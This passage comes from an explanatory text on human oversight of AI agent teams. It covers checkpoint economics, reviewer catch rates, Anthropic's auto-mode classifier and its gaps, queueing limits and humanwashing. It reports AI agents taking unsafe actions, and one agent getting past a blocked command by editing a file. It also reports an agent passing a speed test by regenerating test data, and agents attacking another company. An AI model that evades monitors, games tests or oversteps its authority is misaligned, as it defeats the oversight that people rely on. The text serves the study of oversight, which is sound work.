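An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Even then, a system that asks for approval only when confidence is below a threshold can miss many errors. Suppose the agents take 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and report low confidence on half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The officer gets 59 requests, which include ten of the errors, and the other ten errors go through. Checking 59 actions at random would catch only about one error, but the threshold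 still misses too many to be relied on for decisions about dispersant.

With the same numbers, asking the officer to review only the decisions on which two agents disagree can work better. Suppose a second agent answers each question separately, is also wrong 20 times, and shares ten of those errors with the first. The two disagree on 20 decisions, so the officer finds ten of the first agent's errors with 20 requests instead of 59. The ten shared errors still get through, and the second agent adds computing costs. The system has to compare the answers before the agents read one another's, because the fifteen agents that Chen and colleagues studied converged after several rounds and often abandoned the right answer in the process.

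A track record is a firmer basis than either. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an agent's results on a published test and updating them after each success or failure on the actual job. For example, if the starting estimate counts as 18 successes in 20 attempts, or 90 per cent, ten more successes raise it to 28 in 30, or 93 per cent, and the software can require checks a little less often. How much weight to give the starting estimate is a judgement call. An agent's record also becomes out of date when the agent switches to a new model.

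### When a checkpoint pays for itself

A checkpoint is worth its cost if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of the review and the delay:

p × L × q > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of pausing. Take an action with a 2 per cent chance of error, a $10,000 loss and a $40 review:

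| | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a review | $200 | $200 |
| Loss that the review prevents | $180 | $30 |
| Cost of the review | $40 | $40 |
| Net result | $140 gained | $10 lost |

The action, price and stakes are the same in both columns. The reviewer must catch at least 20 per cent of the errors ($40 ÷ $200) for the checkpoint to break even, so a designer who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell whether the checkpoint helps. The next section covers measured catch rates.

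L should include only the loss the check can prevent. If someone can reverse a wrong booking the next day for $500, L is $500, and even the better reviewer prevents only $9 of loss. This is the main reason to treat irreversible actions separately.

The delay in c depends on whether other work can continue during the review. The officer can read the equipment list while the drift model is still running, so no one waits, but a review of the boat orders holds up every boat. Reviewers also stop some sound actions by mistake. If they stop 2 per cent of them, at $1,000 of delay each, that adds about $20 to the average cost of a review.

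The error rate is usually estimated from a small sample. Suppose a team checks 200 past actions and finds four errors. The estimate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors is worthwhile at any rate above 0.44 per cent, so the checkpoint is justified across the whole interval. The reviewer who catches 15 per cent is worthwhile only above 2.7 per cent, and the sample is too small to show whether the true rate is higher than that.

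A rare catastrophe and frequent small losses can also have the same average loss, but few organisations should treat them as equal. Some decisions need a human whatever the average loss. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of automated decisions with legal effect on a person, which European data protection law restricts.

A 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on information security suggests a limit on total spending of about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The $40 review is well below that, at 20 per cent of the $200 expected loss. However, the result assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, which isn't true of a single check at a fixed price. A check that catches 90 per cent of errors would be worth up to $180, or 90 per cent of the expected loss.

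### How far apart to put the checks

In a long task, a late check also means more work to redo. Suppose a task has 30 steps and each has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong. A person checks after every k steps and never misses an error, and after an error the agents redo the whole block. A block succeeds with probability 0.98ᵏ, so it takes 1/0.98ᵏ attempts on average, and the expected number of steps for the whole task is:

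Steps = 30 / 0.98ᵏ

One check at the end gives 30/0.98³⁰, or about 55 steps. A check every five steps gives about 33, but the person has to check six or seven times instead of once or twice. The last two columns in the table add the time spent on checks, first assuming each check takes as long as one step, then as long as five.

| Check after every | Expected steps | Expected checks | Total, short checks | Total, long checks |
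|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 30.6 | 30.6 | 61 | 184 |
| 5 steps | 33.2 | 6.6 | 40 | 66 |
| 10 steps | 36.7 | 3.7 | 40 | 55 |
| 15 steps | 40.6 | 2.7 | 43 | 54 |
| 30 steps | 55.0 | 1.8 | 57 | 64 |

When checks are short, checking at every step is worse than checking once at the end. For small error rates, the best spacing is roughly the square root of r/p, where r is the length of a check measured in steps and p is the error rate. That gives about 7 steps for the short checks and 16 for the long ones. Halving an agent's error rate therefore increases the best spacing by only about 40 per cent.

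### Testing calculated checkpoints on people

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed version of this calculation. After an agent finished, their eight participants generally checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked doing all of this at the end.

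The model estimates the time for each part of that pattern. For a possible next check, it adds up:

- the time to confirm the result
- the chance that every step so far is right, times the best achievable time for the rest of the task
- for each step where the first error could be, the chance of that error, times the time to find it, redo the work and finish from there

A program finds the checkpoint positions that minimize expected time by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. Steps can have different error rates, so the checks tend to cluster where the agent is unreliable.

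In the main experiment, 48 people from a university supervised a simulated agent. Each did three kinds of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Steps done correctly | Time with calculated checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 225 seconds | 48 seconds (17%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 216 seconds | 17 seconds (7%) |
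| *Overcooked*, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 265 seconds | 49 seconds (16%) |

The calculated checks cut total time by an average of 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came when the agent made an error early, where the checks cut total time by about 29 per cent. They saved about 2 per cent for errors in the middle and added 4.5 per cent for late ones. Each check also took 38 per cent less time, because people had fewer steps to think about. The best place for a checkpoint seems to be soon after the plan, once the first results are in.

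The average probably overstates the method's benefit, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates in the table, an agent would complete about a third of its runs without one, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time. On the other hand, the first error in a run is more likely to come early than late, whereas the experiment spread errors evenly across positions. The participants also compared the calculated checkpoints only with a check at the end. A simple rule such as "check every four steps" might have worked just as well.

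The model counts only time, which makes it a poor guide for decisions about dispersant. It could assign the same minute of correction time to a wrong item in a shopping basket and a deleted archive, even though the archive can't be restored. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. They also found that people misjudge where checks belong. One participant wanted frequent checks for a complex task like planning a trip and only a final check for groceries, but agents often failed at the shopping task.

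### When there is too little attention to go round

The pause rule considers one action at a time, as if the officer could always spare a few minutes. Daull and colleagues treat the person's time as the scarce resource. For CollabToolBuilder, they write the choice of which steps a person should guide as a small optimisation problem:

Maximise Σ SᵢXᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢXᵢ ≤ T

Xᵢ is 1 if the person reviews item i and 0 if not, Sᵢ is the expected benefit of the review, tᵢ is the time it takes, and T is the time available. An item is eligible only if a trigger has marked it as needing guidance. Suppose the officer has 20 minutes and three requests are waiting. Reviewing the dispersant plan would take 20 minutes, with an expected benefit of $9,000. Reviewing the estuary and marina boom plans would take ten minutes each, with expected benefits of $6,000 and $5,500. The two boom plans give the highest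 total, $11,500, so the officer reviews them and not the dispersant plan. Because the calculation can leave out any item, the time for mandatory reviews has to be subtracted from the 20 minutes first.

Daull and colleagues also intend their formula to keep unreliable agents in check, but it doesn't, because it requires each agent's chance of success to be above a minimum and no choice of reviews changes that chance. A single unreliable agent would therefore leave the problem without a solution. In their more sensible written explanation, the system calls a person when the agent's reliability falls below the minimum and the benefit exceeds the cost. In the working system, people set the triggers by hand or with simple rules, so the ten-participant experiment didn't test the formula. The formula also adds benefits together as if they were independent, although correcting a specification may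 remove the need to check the program written from it.

Darapaneni and colleagues work out what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review. Their expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β describes how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest share:

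a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

If h is at least as large as c, it is best to review everything. If errors don't spread (β = 0), it is best to review everything or nothing, depending on whether h or c is larger. In between, the formula supports partial review.

With β at 1.5, the book gives an optimum of 0.78 for a low-stakes agent and 0.08 for a medium-stakes one. These figures are correct if h is 0.3c and 0.8c respectively, but the text describes the low-stakes harm as "a third" of the review cost, which would give 0.67. This small slip raises the share of actions that need review from 22 to 33 per cent. A result this sensitive needs good measurements, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated h or β for a real system. They offer the formula only to show the general shape of the relationship.

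It also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share q, the optimal unreviewed share becomes (c − qh)/(2βh). For the medium-stakes agent, it would rise from 8 to 37 per cent if reviewers caught 15 per cent of errors, because fewer reviews would be worth their cost. A single share also doesn't identify which actions to review, so Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate level for each class of action, with some classes fixed at full review.

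### What users say about being asked

People who use agents every day seem to mind some checkpoints much more than others. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users who were happy with their control over it mostly set limits before a run or looked at the result afterwards. One user's only rule was "nothing sends without a human", and the agent handled the rest of the run.

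The complaints were about permission prompts during a run. One user kept getting prompts on a Mac Mini for things they had already told the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval boxes never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

Ma and colleagues distinguish between a gate, which the user sets once; a record, which the user can read later; and a request, which somebody has to answer while the agent waits. Only the request takes up the user's time during the run. The wider figures are consistent with this. Posts about how well the agent did its task described the value at stake (such as autonomy or dependability) as met in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for posts about supervising it.

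The evidence about checkpoints is thin, though. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and a language model labelled the posts. The account of checks before, during and after a run comes from one researcher's reading of 40 excerpts.

It also appears to contradict the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 77 per cent of participants disagreed that checks along the way disrupted their work. The likely explanation is that those participants were sitting in front of a four-minute task with nothing else to do, while the OpenClaw users had delegated the work so that they could leave. A request partway through a run disrupts someone who has to come back more than someone who is already watching.

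Some of the annoyance is avoidable. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software can check whether an earlier approval already covers an action, which would have stopped the Mac Mini's repeated prompts. This check isn't safe if the approval is vague. "Yes, move the boats" might cover one trip or a week of them, so each approval should record which actions it covers and when it expires.

Gates depend on the user foreseeing the problem. The officer can ban dispersant near the shellfish beds on Monday but have no rule for a school of porpoises that appears on Tuesday. The agents therefore still need to send requests during the run, and these should go to the officer's phone rather than a screen no one is watching. A later section covers how the agents wait and resume.

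### When one agent's error becomes another's input

In a team, one agent's mistake usually spreads to others. If the drift agent puts the wrong current speed into the shared memory, the planning agent treats it as a fact. The boom plan can then follow correctly from the forecast and still protect the wrong bay. A reviewer who only compares the boat orders with the boom plan will miss the error, because the two match.

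As an error passes through later steps, the loss tends to grow and the chance of catching it tends to fall, so it is better to check a result before many others depend on it. Suppose a forecast has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and feeds twelve boat orders, each of which wastes $1,500 if the forecast is wrong. The expected loss is 0.02 × $18,000, or $360. A $40 check of the forecast that catches 90 per cent of errors reduces that loss by $324. Checking the twelve orders instead would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer could spot a bad forecast from a boat order, because at $40 each the checks would cost $480, more than the entire expected loss.

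The software also has to keep the forecast out of the shared memory until the officer has approved it. Otherwise the planning agent starts planning from it during the review, and any error the officer finds has to be traced through everything the agent has written since.

Long chains of delegation are risky even without a single large mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that each handover loses a share ε of what the person originally intended, so that after k handovers the loss is:

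Intent lost = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If each handover loses 3 per cent of what remains of the original intention, five handovers lose 14.1 per cent and ten lose 26.3 per cent. A perfect check after the fifth of ten handovers restores the original intention and reduces the final loss to 14.1 per cent. A check that recovers only half of what was lost reduces it to 20.2 per cent.

The 3 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement. Real handovers also vary, since an agent that passes on a number may lose nothing while one that summarises a ten-page brief may lose a lot. The formula leaves out later agents that notice the problem and ask about it, as well as agents that make matters worse by filling a gap with a confident guess.

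Two of the book's recommendations don't depend on the exact figure. The first is that no agent should receive more authority than the agent that assigned its task, which limits the damage a distorted instruction can do. The second is that at least one agent in the chain should check against an independent source. At the spill, a helicopter photograph would expose a wrong forecast, while a second agent reading the same shared memory would probably confirm the forecast.

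Checks on single actions also miss mistakes that arise only when actions are combined, such as the two approvals that were each sensible but together left the ferry terminal unprotected. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software that intercepts actions checks each one with a little recent history, while the orchestrator tracks what all the agents have done and can refer a problem to a person. At the spill, the officer would approve the combined boom plan as well as the individual requests, on a map that marks every site without protection.

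Darapaneni and colleagues list how errors spread as one of the things nobody has measured in working systems. A team could start by recording how many later results relied on each error before anyone noticed it.

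## How well people review, and how many agents one person can supervise

A checkpoint can do more harm than good if the reviewer misses most errors, so its value depends on how well people review. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where agents ask for permission many times a day and the software records the answers.

### How people use approval prompts

For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve each action unless they switched the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used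 it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it next stops.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve every step (human in the loop), so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). The data fit this account, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest from the start. The data also don't show how often interruptions catch mistakes. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by reason, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

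More automatic approval doesn't prove that people trust the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. On the simplest tasks that Anthropic examined, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

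In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent were harmless. The contrast with plans is more suggestive of carelessness, because a plan describes the work in words before it starts, while a prompt shows one command out of dozens. However, some people presumably reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found an error.

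Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work on people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had allowed everything in advance in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information to judge the request in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

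### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

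The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share of commands blocked only slightly, from 89.0 per cent with the classifier alone to 89.6 per cent (943 commands). The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. They were unfamiliar with the codebase, so they were unlikely to have any information that the classifier lacked.

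People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, about 17 per cent early and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the study by He and colleagues, people who edited plans likewise checked results less carefully later in the session. But each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the people who approved fastest also got through the most prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between people rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. Even the early rate is below the 20 per cent of errors a reviewer would need to catch for the $40 review in the previous section to be worthwhile.

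### How the classifier decides, and when it returns control

In "auto mode", the classifier replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action. File reads, file searches and actions that match a narrow rule the user has already set go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can normally inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including typed commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

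The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second, in which the model reasons through the case before it decides. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Unauthorised actions let through (52 real ones) | Data leaks let through (1,000 artificial ones) |
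|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, which keeps out any instructions an attacker has hidden in them. However, if the agent proposes cancelling job 4812 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

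It then compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover things like destroying data, disabling security logs and skipping a required review. After looking for exceptions, it checks what the user has authorised. "Clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. It may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. Only blocked actions count toward these limits, so a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows does not return control to a person.

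In a team, the classifier also checks a task when the orchestrator hands it to another agent. The second agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so anything the orchestrator invented would look like something the user asked for. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

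The 17 per cent in the table is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. This is a mistake about what the user meant, which the user is usually best placed to judge.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and gains if people let it run for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. The experiment was large and had a simple outcome, but its testers were not protecting anything of their own. Someone whose own customer database was at risk would probably read a deletion command more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment for the classifier or the testers, and a reviewer who refused everything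 would have scored 100 per cent. The 0.4 per cent in the table suggests that the classifier isn't refusing everything, but there is no comparable figure for the testers.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If cautious users keep manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the reviewing were better.

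The day after Anthropic published its main finding, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of such tools, agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, than about accidents.

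Anthropic cites a test of that risk, which it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that one attack got past auto mode 80 per cent of the time, and recommended running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach.

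In an earlier independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were vague, such as tidying up old computing jobs when some belonged to colleagues. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let through 115 of them (81 per cent). Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode's classifier does not check. In one case, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job, but the agent could get the same effect by deleting the job from a list in a file. Of the actions it did check, the classifier allowed 70 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

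Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 per cent with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and it included no human reviewers, who might have done just as badly. The test does show where the classifier is weak. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7 per cent without any checks to only 32.8 per cent, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

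The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers use) themselves. This division is sensible because a classifier reviews better than a tired person when the danger is visible in the command, but is much less reliable when the danger depends on whose job it is or what the user meant.

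### What watching does to people

Once the prompts are removed, the user has to watch for the rare case that needs a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems with this kind of job in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Because the machine does the ordinary work, the operator stops practising the skills needed in an emergency. The operator must also monitor the machine, which is exhausting. Operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training than before, even though they seem to do less.

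After two years of having agents plan every boom, the officer at the spill may no longer be able to draw up a boom plan alone, even though that officer may be the only person allowed to overrule the agents.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, those who had only watched it were slower to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had kept some control. People who are "out of the loop" in this sense mainly lack information, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing*, and may still have the authority to act.

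People who see too many prompts stop reading them. Auto mode reduces this problem by showing fewer prompts, but it could also make people more likely to lose track of the work. For example, when it hands the decision to a person after twenty blocked actions, that person may not have looked at the session for an hour.

One remedy is to give the officer some decisions that are worth making for their own sake. For example, the officer could rank the threatened sites each morning before seeing the agents' ranking. This would take perhaps ten minutes, keep the skill in use and reveal any disagreement with the agents early. However, an officer supervising several agents may not have the time.

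### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines a person can run with a formula called fan-out:

Fan-out = (N + A) / A

N is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and A is how long it then needs attention. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, fan-out is (20 + 4) / 4 = 6. In every 24-minute cycle, the officer spends four minutes on each of six agents and has no time left over.

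The result depends heavily on both numbers. If the officer needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, A rises to five minutes and fan-out falls to 25 / 5 = 5. Running time varies even more. In Anthropic's February study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so an officer who spends four minutes on each agent could supervise only one. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted about 45 minutes, which would allow twelve. Twenty minutes without attention was therefore unusual for a programming agent at the time.

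N also has to count only the time when the agent works acceptably. If an agent runs for 20 minutes but heads in the wrong direction after five, N is five minutes and fan-out is 9 / 4, or about two. A team that sets N by how long its agents can run will give each person too many agents.

### When requests queue

Fan-out also assumes that the agents take turns, each stopping just as the officer finishes with the one before. Real requests bunch together, and a queue forms long before the officer is fully busy. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one person answers them in order:

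Average time from request to answer = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the officer can answer in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. If each request takes four minutes to answer, μ is 15. If λ is 12, the result is 1 / (15 − 12) hours, or 20 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Officer's time in use | Average time from request to answer | Still unanswered after 30 minutes |
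|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 1% |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Going from 12 requests an hour to 14 adds eight minutes of work per hour but triples the average time to an answer. At 15, the queue grows indefinitely. The last column matters most for agents that act unless someone objects within a set time. With a 30-minute limit and 12 requests an hour, more than a fifth of the actions would go ahead before the officer had dealt with them.

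These figures assume that requests arrive independently, that most reviews are short but a few are long, that the load stays constant for hours, and that the officer takes no breaks and never slows down. If every review took exactly four minutes, the averages would fall to 12 minutes at 12 requests an hour and 32 minutes at 14. But a change in the wind might make every agent send requests at the same time, which is worse than random arrival.

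The model also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets. That is roughly true of agents that go on working while they wait. Agents that stop at a checkpoint send nothing more until they get an answer, so the queue can never be longer than the team. Suppose each agent runs for 20 minutes on average and then needs four, with both times varying at random:

| Agents | Officer's time in use | Average time from request to answer | Agents at work, on average |
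|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 7 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 10 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 14 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 28 minutes | 5.0 |

Fan-out allows the officer six agents. With perfect timing, five would work while the officer dealt with the sixth, but with random timing only four would be working. Doubling the team to twelve adds one more working agent and nearly triples the time to an answer, because most of the extra agents would be waiting for the officer.

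If a second officer helps with a queue of 14 requests an hour, the average time to a decision falls from an hour to about five minutes. But each officer then sees only half the decisions, so they are more likely to approve requests that are sensible individually but make a bad plan together. Urgent requests can also go to the front of the queue, as a dispersant decision should, though everything else then waits longer.

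Neither calculation includes the decline in attention. An officer who answers 12 requests an hour will have answered 50 in a little over four hours. Judgement is unlikely to improve over a long shift, but it isn't clear whether four-minute requests tire people as quickly as the short prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) agrees that human judgement is becoming the bottleneck, since agents write and test programs much faster than people can check them. It argues that adding agents to review other agents can't remove the risk of approving faulty work if all of them work from the same incomplete requirements, even if it shortens the queue. In one of its examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made it six times faster by having it generate the test data afresh instead of storing them. The new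 version passed every correctness test because the test data were predictable and nobody had specified that the program must store the data.

### Review in name only

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean presenting weak human review as a safeguard. Like greenwashing, it uses reassuring language to make a system look good. They object that "human in the loop" sounds safe but doesn't specify what the person does or whether that improves the outcome. A company that adds a nominal reviewer may also take legal rights away from the people affected, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

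*Humanwashing* is an argument rather than a study, and it doesn't measure how common the practice is. In Anthropic's experiment, all 1,053 dangerous commands went to a person for approval, and 910 of them would have run. A company could have truthfully advertised that approval step while hiding the result. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim, which a supplier can't answer without giving a catch rate.

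Reducing the number of prompts is the most direct remedy. In the simple queue, cutting requests from 14 an hour to seven reduces the average time to an answer from 60 minutes to under eight. The risk depends on how the prompts are removed, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the trade-offs. An "always allow" button saves the user from repeated prompts but quietly widens what the agent may do, while a sandbox keeps the limits in place only if someone has set it up correctly. Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one, but doesn't cover actions the plan leaves out.

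Users can also write the limits themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules in which people without a software background describe, in ordinary language, the consequences they want to prevent. A rule can settle a later request or send it back to the user. The study compares these rules with approval of every action and with automated review, and measures completed work, blocked overreach, the number of prompts and the user's total time. A test of any method that reduces prompts needs all four measures, because allowing every action would also eliminate prompts.

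The prompts that remain should be quick to check. Most products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information to judge by, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. For the spill officer, "Send order 4412?" is hard to judge. The prompt could instead say "Moves the last 300 metres of boom from the ferry terminal to the estuary; reversing this takes five hours", which takes a few seconds to read.

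This matters most when each action is acceptable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists them chronologically and the other groups them by the consequence the actions are leading to. Any difference in results between those two must therefore come from the arrangement, although with 20 people per screen the study can detect only a large difference. At the spill, the second kind of screen would group the two approvals that together left the ferry terminal unprotected.

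Supervisors can plant test cases to measure how well a reviewer catches errors, since real errors are usually too rare to use. In an example about checking automated graders, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, assumes 1,000 items of which 20 are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 contains two defects on average, and missing one of two changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A supervisor who plants 20 bad requests over a few weeks gets a better but still rough estimate. If the reviewer catches three, the measured rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 36 per cent.

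Anthropic's swapped prompt was a planted case of this kind. It measured how attentive the testers were, but it can't show whether planting cases makes people more attentive, because each tester saw only one and had no reason to expect it. Officers who know that any request might be a test have more reason to read each one.

The tests also take up review time. For an officer who gets 12 real requests an hour, adding one planted case for every twenty real requests raises the average time to an answer from 20 to 25 minutes. For an officer who gets 14, the average rises from one hour to more than three. An overloaded officer therefore needs fewer requests, or a colleague to share them, before any tests are added.

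A planted case can also check the software. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a refusal from one that is connected to the point where the action runs. The officer could test this with a bad order to a boat tied up in the harbour. If the crew still receives the order after the officer refuses it, better reviewing won't help.

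## How a person stops, takes over and hands back control

An override is an action by a person that stops, replaces or reverses what the agents are doing. It involves more than giving a command. Suppose a harbour pilot radios the officer at the oil spill to say that two boats are towing a boom into the ferry channel and a ferry is due in forty minutes. The officer has to stop any further orders, get the half-laid boom out of the channel, and later hand control back to agents whose plan still puts the boom there.

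### The steps of an override

| Step | At the spill | What can go wrong in a team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The pilot calls | Each agent's record looks normal, because the fault is in how their orders combine |
| Give the command | "Stop laying boom in the channel" | The officer stops the agent that sent the order, not the one that planned it |
| Stop new actions | Software refuses further boom orders | Orders already in queues still reach the boats |
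| Deal with actions under way | The boats have laid 200 metres out of 300 | Half a boom may be worse than a whole one or none |
| Reach a safe state | The boats pull the boom alongside a quay | Two boats head for the same berth |
| Act by hand | The officer directs the boats by radio | Other agents wait for the stopped work, or start it again |
| Update the agents | The officer records where the boom is now | Some agents still use the old position |
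| Hand back control | The agents may send boom orders again | They send an hour's backlog at once |

Noticing a problem can take far longer than all the other steps. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI didn't trace the attack to them until 20 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI couldn't use its controls over the agents, however good, to stop an attack it hadn't yet traced to them.

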